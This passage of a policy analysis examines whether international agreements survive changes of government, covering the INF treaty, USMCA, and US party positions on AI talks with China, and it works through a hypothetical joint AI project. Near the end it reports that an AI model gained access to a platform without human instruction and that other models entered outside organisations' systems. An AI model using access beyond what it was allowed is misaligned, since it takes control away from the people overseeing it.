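But the breach did not make withdrawal inevitable. Obama had also concluded that the missile violated the treaty, yet he stayed in it for the rest of his presidency, hoping to bring Russia back into compliance. Trump also wanted to be free to match China, which had many missiles of this type and had never joined. The treaty therefore ended partly because Russia breached it and partly because the American government's aims changed. Even a list that recorded which country withdrew from each agreement would omit these causes and show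 only an American exit.

### When the president turns on his own agreement

The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) gave the opposition more influence over the text than almost any other American agreement. Trump signed it in November 2018 to replace the North American Free Trade Agreement. Democrats had just won the House of Representatives, which had to pass the law to carry it out. During 2019 a group of House Democrats bargained with Trump's trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, who took their demands to Canada and Mexico. That December the three governments signed a protocol that changed the agreement in several ways:

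- It created a fast procedure for penalising individual factories that deny workers their union rights.
- It stopped a government from blocking a dispute by refusing to let a panel form.
- It removed a rule that would have given makers of new biological drugs ten years of protection from cheaper copies.

Unlike the Republicans who bargained over New START, House Democrats reopened a signed agreement, the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, and got much of what they wanted. They then voted for it 193 to 38. When the presidency changed parties in 2021, Joe Biden's administration kept the agreement and repeatedly used the procedure Democrats had demanded for labor complaints at individual factories.

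After returning to office, Trump imposed tariffs of 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico in March 2025, citing emergencies over drugs and migration. Within days he exempted goods that met the agreement's rules, but he also raised separate tariffs on products such as steel and cars. In April the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency he had declared over Canada, with all the Democrats and four Republicans in favor, but the House did not take up the resolution that year. The Democrats still defended the agreement they had helped write, but they lacked the votes to protect it.

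The agreement's review clause then gave Trump another way to press for changes, because each government had to state on 1 July 2026 whether it wanted to extend the agreement for another 16 years. Marcelo Ebrard, Mexico's economy minister, explained beforehand in Xinhua's *Mexico to formally seek 16-year USMCA extension* (2026) that a refusal would not end the agreement, and that at worst it would continue for ten more years. No government had given the six months' notice needed to withdraw, and most trade between Mexico and the United States remained free of tariffs.

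The United States refused to extend the North American trade agreement, so the three countries will review it every year until it expires in 2036, unless they agree to renew it. Lawder (2026), in *US declines to extend North American trade deal*, reported that the administration wanted changes that would bring manufacturing jobs home and reduce trade deficits. Trump had leaned against renewal to keep negotiating with each neighbour separately, according to Datoc (2026), in *Trump won't renew trade agreement with Canada and Mexico*. Later that month his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, defended a threat of new tariffs on Canada and said he hoped to offer the three leaders "interim arrangements" by the end of the year (Global News, *Greer defends Canada tariff threat, says CUSMA 'options' coming this year*, 2026).

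Koremenos's coffee example shows how a planned renegotiation can keep an agreement in force when conditions change. A clause that schedules one can also help the strongest member pressure the others, especially when it is willing to raise tariffs in the meantime. Mendoza (2026) reported in *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* that by November 2026 the United States was taxing about $20 billion of Canadian goods at 50%. The agreement was still in force, so a study that relied on the State Department's list would count it as having lasted.

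Opposition support could not have prevented this, since the president who turned against the agreement had made it himself. Canada and Mexico would have needed protection from the American president, such as a law limiting his power to impose tariffs on them. The Democrats could pass such a law once they take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could veto it.

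## Opposition support for membership of a joint AI project

The two US parties' statements about AI talks with China are the best guide to how they would treat membership of a joint AI project. The comparison is imperfect because a project among allies would avoid the strongest objection to those talks, distrust of the Chinese government. But the statements give some idea of which limits each party might accept and what it would want in return.

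Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Balance of power latest*). They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January (Rosenberg, 2026, *Schumer Wins Senate Leadership Battle, Promises ‘Economic Populism’*). Donald Trump remains president until January 2029, so the Democrats will still be the opposition party even though they will control Congress.

### What Democrats have asked for

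On 23 September 2026, the day before a planned summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wrote to Trump about AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes the letter at length. The senators supported talks with China at the highest level and wanted them to cover standards for developing and testing advanced models, monitoring, human control over autonomous systems, and technical ways of verifying an agreement. They also thought American safety would require "international cooperation with many countries", which could include a joint project, but they wanted to start with China.

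The senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). They cited US-Soviet arms agreements as proof that rivals can agree on verification. In the meantime, they wanted Congress and AI companies to keep strengthening domestic safeguards.

This is early advice from an opposition, given before any text exists, but it came from only 17 of the 47 Democrats then in the Senate. A treaty backed by every Republican in the next Senate would still need 23 Democratic votes, so the 17 signers would not be enough even if all of them were still senators.

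House Democrats sent their own letters that month. Several, including Sara Jacobs and Ami Bera, called for sustained talks with China on AI risks. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona circulated a broader appeal for Trump to lead an international effort to set AI rules, according to *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules* (Gold, 2026).

The Democratic leader in the Senate, Charles Schumer, instead prioritized tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. On the day of Van Hollen's letter, he accused Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). A senator can support both policies, but China objects to the controls, so a government trying to satisfy Schumer would make Van Hollen's agreement harder to negotiate. In December Schumer beat Van Hollen by a reported 38 votes to 12 to remain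 leader. The contest was mostly about party strategy, so the result is weak evidence of Democratic opinion on AI, but it left Schumer in charge of the Senate's agenda.

### Where Republicans stand

In a speech at the United Nations shortly before the September summit, Trump rejected limits on AI development, the Greek news site Enikos (2026) reported. Senate Republicans hold a wider range of views.

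Senator Jim Banks of Indiana set out the most detailed Republican position in a letter of 13 May to five senior officials (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight*, 2026). He opposed an AI "grand bargain" or arms control agreement with China because he thought China would cheat and monitoring would be harder than with nuclear weapons. He also wanted the United States to be the first to build AI that outperforms people at AI research. But he wrote that it was unresolved whether people could keep powerful systems under control, and doubted that voluntary agreements with companies were enough.

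Banks proposed that if the United States would want to adopt a policy for its own security "even if we knew the PRC may cheat", it should explore whether China would do the same. Many safety measures could meet this standard, including incident reporting and protection against theft, but a limit on how far American developers may advance AI probably could not.

When Semafor asked senators in May about planned AI talks with China, their answers did not follow party lines. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the talks and spoke of "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was wary because he expected China to steal intellectual property.

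The parties sounded further apart by September, when the talks had become part of a larger argument about Trump's dealings with Xi. IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026) reports that the Republican Steve Daines praised the two leaders' engagement, while the Democrat Ron Wyden said Trump was "giving away the store". Wyden's complaint was mainly about trade, and a president who puts AI into a wider bargain with China gives the opposition more reasons to vote against it.

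The parties have also struggled to agree on AI safety at home. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, said in September that Congress could guard against the most serious threats without harming America's lead, according to *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026). Two weeks later, talks between the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a safety bill were at a standstill, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that there would be no committee action before the election. Members of a joint project would need to agree on many of the same questions, and American negotiators would have no domestic law to start from.

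Chip controls are the main exception. Senator Jim Banks introduced a bill to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military, with two Republican cosponsors and three Democratic ones, Elizabeth Warren, Catherine Cortez Masto and Jeanne Shaheen (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). A House committee voted 42 to 0 for another bill, which would require technology for tracking where chips are.

These positions suggest what each party would want in return for its votes, although no senator has stated any conditions. Trump's hostility to limits would help him with sceptics, much as hawkish records helped Republican presidents on arms control. He is more vulnerable on chips, because his administration has loosened some export controls that both parties want to tighten, so Democrats would probably ask him for stricter ones. A Democratic president would have more trouble with sceptics, and Republicans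 would probably ask for money or guarantees to protect the American lead.

### Understandings that needed no votes

None of the AI agreements between the United States and China so far has depended on opposition support. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state" actors (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In September, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November, they agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

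All three look like political commitments, and they require little of either side. A joint project that pooled money and computing power would be a much larger undertaking, and the informal method would give partners little assurance.

The administration has been secretive about its domestic arrangements too. An executive order of 2 June let the government review powerful models for up to 30 days before release if their developers agreed. In August the administration said it had finished the framework for these reviews but did not disclose its contents. Fortune (2026) cited a Politico report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and suggested edits. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and four colleagues wrote to ask how the government was judging models (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Democrats were still pressing for answers in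 October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

Three companies had a chance to change the text while senior opposition senators were still asking what was in it. If the administration negotiated a joint project in the same way, Democrats would not see the terms until it was too late to change them.

### Three proposals for a joint project

*Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most demanding kind of project, in which member states would fund a single, highly secure organisation and ban the development of advanced AI everywhere else. Member states would share the benefits among themselves, and companies could still build narrower systems. The paper expressly sets aside whether such a ban is politically feasible and what legislation it would require.

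*A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2024) calls on governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, for 20 years. The institutions it proposes include a joint research laboratory. A 20-year promise would have to survive several presidential elections.

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) used Intelsat as their model instead. The United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. Members invested in the system and voted roughly in proportion to their shares, and the United States began with 61%. The first agreement was explicitly interim, and permanent terms replaced it in 1973. An AI project on this model would mainly require capital from its members and offer them a commercial return.

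These proposals concentrate on how to design the institution and give much less attention to how it would survive an election. Intelsat's history provides part of an answer. Congress passed a law in 1962 that created a company to hold the American stake, and the United States then joined by executive agreement. Both houses had therefore voted on the policy before the negotiation, and the agreement did not need the two-thirds Senate vote required for a treaty. Intelsat remained an intergovernmental organisation until 2001. Its profits probably did more than any promise to keep members in, and an AI project might keep its members for the same reason if it gave each of them regular access to valuable models.

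A ban on AI development outside the joint project offers a later government less, because it imposes costs every year, above all on the country with the strongest companies, while its main benefit is preventing a disaster. Opposition support is therefore more important for the first two proposals than for the third.

### Counting the votes

The table uses the Senate that will meet in January 2027 and assumes that all 100 senators vote.

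| Way of joining | Votes needed | Democrats needed if all 44 Republicans agree | Republicans needed if all 56 Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 senators | 23 | 11 |
| Law approving the agreement | A House majority, and 60 senators to end debate | 16, plus some in the House | 4 |
| Executive agreement that Congress can disapprove by law | 34 senators to sustain a veto | None | None |
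| Sole executive agreement or political commitment | None | None | None |

The last two rows understate the opposition's power. Congress has to fund a joint project through ordinary legislation, which takes a majority of the House and usually 60 senators. Democrats will control the House from January. Trump could join a project without them and perhaps start it with the government's existing staff and computers, but he could not fund it for long.

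A treaty, by contrast, requires the most opposition votes but provides no money, which the House would still have to approve separately, as with New START. A single law could approve membership, authorise the contributions and restrict withdrawal, so that each side would get its part of the bargain at the same time. For a project that depends on money, this is probably the best way for the United States to join, although a two-thirds vote would be a stronger sign of commitment.

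A restriction on withdrawal would also be fairly hard to remove. Ending Senate debate on a repeal bill would take 60 votes, so 41 senators could block repeal. But a president might ignore the restriction and claim that Congress has no power to impose it. The courts have not settled whether it does.

### A worked example

Suppose that in February 2027 the United States, Britain and Australia begin negotiating a ten-year project. Each would contribute money, staff and computing power, and promise that only the project would build AI that can carry out AI research without human help. The United States could then beat China to the threshold that worries Banks, within a project its allies help to govern.

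The agreement and timetable below are invented, and the choices in them are inferred from the earlier cases. Given what Trump said at the United Nations, his administration may never propose such an agreement.

| Date | Step | What the opposition can still change |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Leaders see the negotiating aims | Membership, aims and whether to accept a limit at all |
| March to August | Observers see each draft | Any term the partners will agree to |
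| September | Governments circulate a nearly final text, and endorsers state their conditions in writing | Specific clauses |
| October | Signature | Only conditions, spending and domestic law |
| November 2027 to February 2028 | The three legislatures consider the agreement | The same |
| March 2028 | The agreement enters into force | Budgets and oversight |

#### Whom to brief

The first American briefing could go to the two parties' leaders in each house and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. Administrations already share their most sensitive secrets with this group of eight, half of whom belong to the opposition. Members of Congress can see classified material without security clearances, but their aides need them, and getting one can take months. The administration should start clearing one or two aides for each observer before the talks begin.

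A larger observer group, modeled on the one the Senate created in 1985, would follow the negotiations. It should include members of the House, because they will vote on the funding. If the Pentagon or an intelligence agency runs the American side, the law that entitles senior legislators to see nonbinding agreements might not apply, so the administration should promise in writing to give them access.

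The next president may be in neither group. Rosenberg mentions the Democratic senators Elissa Slotkin and Jon Ossoff as possible candidates for 2028, and others will come from outside Congress. The administration cannot brief every candidate on secrets, but it can explain the main terms to all of them. Once the Democrats have chosen a nominee, it can offer the nominee's foreign policy adviser talks like those Hull held with Dulles in 1944. By then the agreement would be in force, so the administration could use these talks only to explain it and answer objections.

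#### Whose endorsement counts

Van Hollen's support would be welcome but would change few minds, since he has already asked for an agreement. Colleagues would learn more from Blumenthal's support, because he doubted the value of talks with China and worried about theft. Warren's support would also matter. She said in September that Congress should set AI export policy by legislation and keep technology executives away from the negotiations.

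Even a Republican administration needs Republican endorsers, because several agreements have ended when a later president from the signer's own party turned against them. Banks is the obvious person to ask. His doubts about arms control are on record, he takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously, and his term runs until January 2031. He might refuse, because he could see any limit on American companies as helping China. If he does, it would be useful to know his reasons before October.

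#### What each partner asks for

In the example, each government would promise in February to brief its opposition by a fixed date, to avoid a last-minute briefing like the one Labor got on AUKUS. Before signing the agreement, each government would also give its partners a public letter from its opposition leader. The letter should state what the party supports and what would make it reconsider. Each government would make these requests to its own opposition, since a foreign official who approached an opposition party could appear to be interfering in domestic politics.

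Britain and Australia would ask for letters from the Democratic leaders in both houses of Congress. They would also want the restriction on withdrawal written into American law, because a letter from Schumer would not bind a president. The United States would ask Australia for the support of the Liberals and Nationals. In Britain it might need letters from both the Conservatives and Reform UK, since either could lead a later government.

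British ministers can usually ratify a treaty once it has been before Parliament for 21 sitting days without an objection. The government would not need opposition votes, so the letters would be the main evidence that the next government would stay in the project.

### Leaks, obstruction and the price of support

Consulting more people raises the risk of a leak, and some leaks would be serious. For example, the exact threshold at which work must move into the project could reveal how advanced American models are. But an opposition mostly needs to judge political terms, such as who pays, who votes, who may leave and what happens to shared equipment, and legislators can do that without seeing a model's design. The administration has already shown drafts of a national security framework to three companies, so it would struggle to argue that no Democrat can be trusted with a draft agreement.

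Observers could still use their access to build a case against the project, as Democrats suspected Jon Kyl of doing with New START. The administration can limit the damage by inviting several members from each party, so that no one person controls what colleagues hear. It can also ask for written objections while the text is still being negotiated, so that an observer who first raises a serious problem after signature would have to explain the delay. None of this would stop a determined opponent, but such a person would probably attack the agreement even without a briefing.

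The concessions Democrats could demand are a bigger problem in this example than the vote count suggests. Only 16 of the 56 Democratic senators would have to join the Republicans to end debate, so no ordinary senator could demand much in return for a vote. Schumer could demand a lot, because the majority leader largely decides which bills reach the floor. When Kyl refused to support New START, Obama turned to other Republicans, but Trump would have nobody to turn to in place of Schumer. The Democratic leaders of the House could also block the bill by keeping it off the floor.

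Written conditions in September would help limit later demands. If Schumer asked publicly for two things and received both, he would find it awkward to ask for a third after the agreement was signed, though he still could, particularly if the project became an issue in the 2028 campaign. The administration should therefore hold back some concessions until the vote and should not promise its partners a date that depends on his goodwill.

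### Consultation and the speed of AI

New START took more than eight months to go from signature to the Senate vote. Banks's letters show how much can happen in AI in less time. In May 2026 he was mainly concerned with Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills. Twelve weeks later he wrote to Bessent about unreleased models. *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reports that by then an OpenAI model had gained access to the AI platform Hugging Face without human instruction, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had inadvertently entered other organisations' systems.

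An agreement with fixed technical limits could therefore be out of date before it took effect, and a legislature that examined those limits line by line would make this more likely. The worked agreement could instead put the limits in an annex that the project's council may revise. The law would set the purpose of the limits and require the council to notify Congress of each change. Opposition legislators would have to accept that they were approving a method for setting limits rather than the limits themselves, and some would refuse to give a council that much discretion.

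Early consultation does not have to delay the vote. The Senate approved the UN Charter 32 days after its signing, partly because senators had helped to write it. In the example, the opposition does its main work between February and September, during talks that would happen anyway. Circulating the text in September and answering the resulting objections adds perhaps four or five weeks.

The five months after signature are harder to shorten. Congress could agree in advance to vote by a deadline, as it does with some trade agreements. The three governments could also follow Intelsat's example and start with an interim arrangement. They might share information about dangerous incidents and begin joint testing while their legislatures considered the rest. These measures would pass Banks's test, since each country would want them whatever the others did.

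If the interim arrangement covers too much and works tolerably well, the government may decide it no longer needs the opposition and never submit the full agreement. Partners could protect themselves by having the interim arrangement expire after, say, 12 months and by saving their most valuable contributions for the full agreement.

If a model created an immediate danger, governments might have only days to act. In that case, they should make a short emergency commitment, brief the opposition leaders the same day and seek approval afterwards. A ten-year project is different because its value depends on governments that have not been elected yet.

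### When a side payment undoes the restraint

Legislators who fear that a joint project will slow the country down may ask for more national AI work outside it. Politicians of both parties would find this easy to support. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* that a congressional hearing in June showed bipartisan support for keeping the American lead. Two senior House Republicans have urged Trump to back low-cost American models against Chinese competition, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

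The money promised for New START was for laboratories and factories, and spending it could not raise the treaty's limit on deployed warheads. AI spending is harder to separate from the work an agreement would limit, because the same chips can train a model for weather forecasting or one that does AI research, and staff can move between the two.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how large the effect could be. Suppose the United States uses 100 units of computing power a year on the most advanced AI development, and the agreement moves 40 of them into the project. To win votes, the president promises new national programmes with another 30 units, officially for other purposes. Let d be the share of the new computing power that ends up in advanced development, either directly or by freeing other chips. Let k be the units of private computing power that each new public unit attracts.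 The net cut in computing power for advanced development outside the project is then 40 − 30 × d × (1 + k) units.

| Share diverted (d) | Net cut with no extra private investment (k = 0) | Net cut if each public unit attracts one private unit (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| Half | 25 | 10 |
| All | 10 | −20 |

If private investment matches the side payment, diverting two-thirds of the new computing power to advanced development outside the project cancels the agreement's entire cut in that development. If more is diverted, there is more of it than before the agreement, and legislators would have funded an increase in what they had voted to limit.

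The calculation counts only spending that would not have happened otherwise. If Congress was going to fund the programmes anyway, their funding does not offset anything the agreement achieved. But the promise is then a smaller concession, as it was with New START, and a well-informed legislator might demand more.

Other countries may react even if little is diverted. Britain and Australia would see the United States join a shared project while expanding its own, and they might keep their best researchers at home in case the shared project failed. China, outside the project, would have reason to think the restraint was a pretence. Each response would weaken the agreement further. The table does not include these responses.

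The most direct remedy is to make the limit cover all large-scale computing, whatever its stated purpose, so that the new programmes fall under it too. Inspectors would then need access to military and commercial data centres, which governments and companies would resist.

Another remedy is to offer concessions that add little to the country's ability to train advanced models. In his letter, Banks asked what facilities and expertise the government needs to evaluate AI systems, when companies should have to report incidents, and how the government would learn of a theft by China. Money for government testing, protecting models from theft, and tracking chips would answer some of his concerns and also help members verify the agreement. It is uncertain whether this would win his support, since he also wants the United States to extend its lead.

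Export controls fit this description too, but other countries would bear part of the cost. One bill in Congress would apply American controls to makers of chip-making equipment in allied countries if their governments did not impose similar ones. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, which makes some of that equipment. If the Netherlands were invited to join the project, agreeing to these controls to win Schumer's support could lead it to decline.

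The partners should see any proposed side payment before signing the agreement, along with an estimate of the computing power it would add. They could then object, ask for a tighter limit or reduce their own contributions. Russia could judge Obama's main promises on nuclear spending because they were public, but much of the new AI spending would probably be classified, so the partners would have to ask for this information as a condition of joining.
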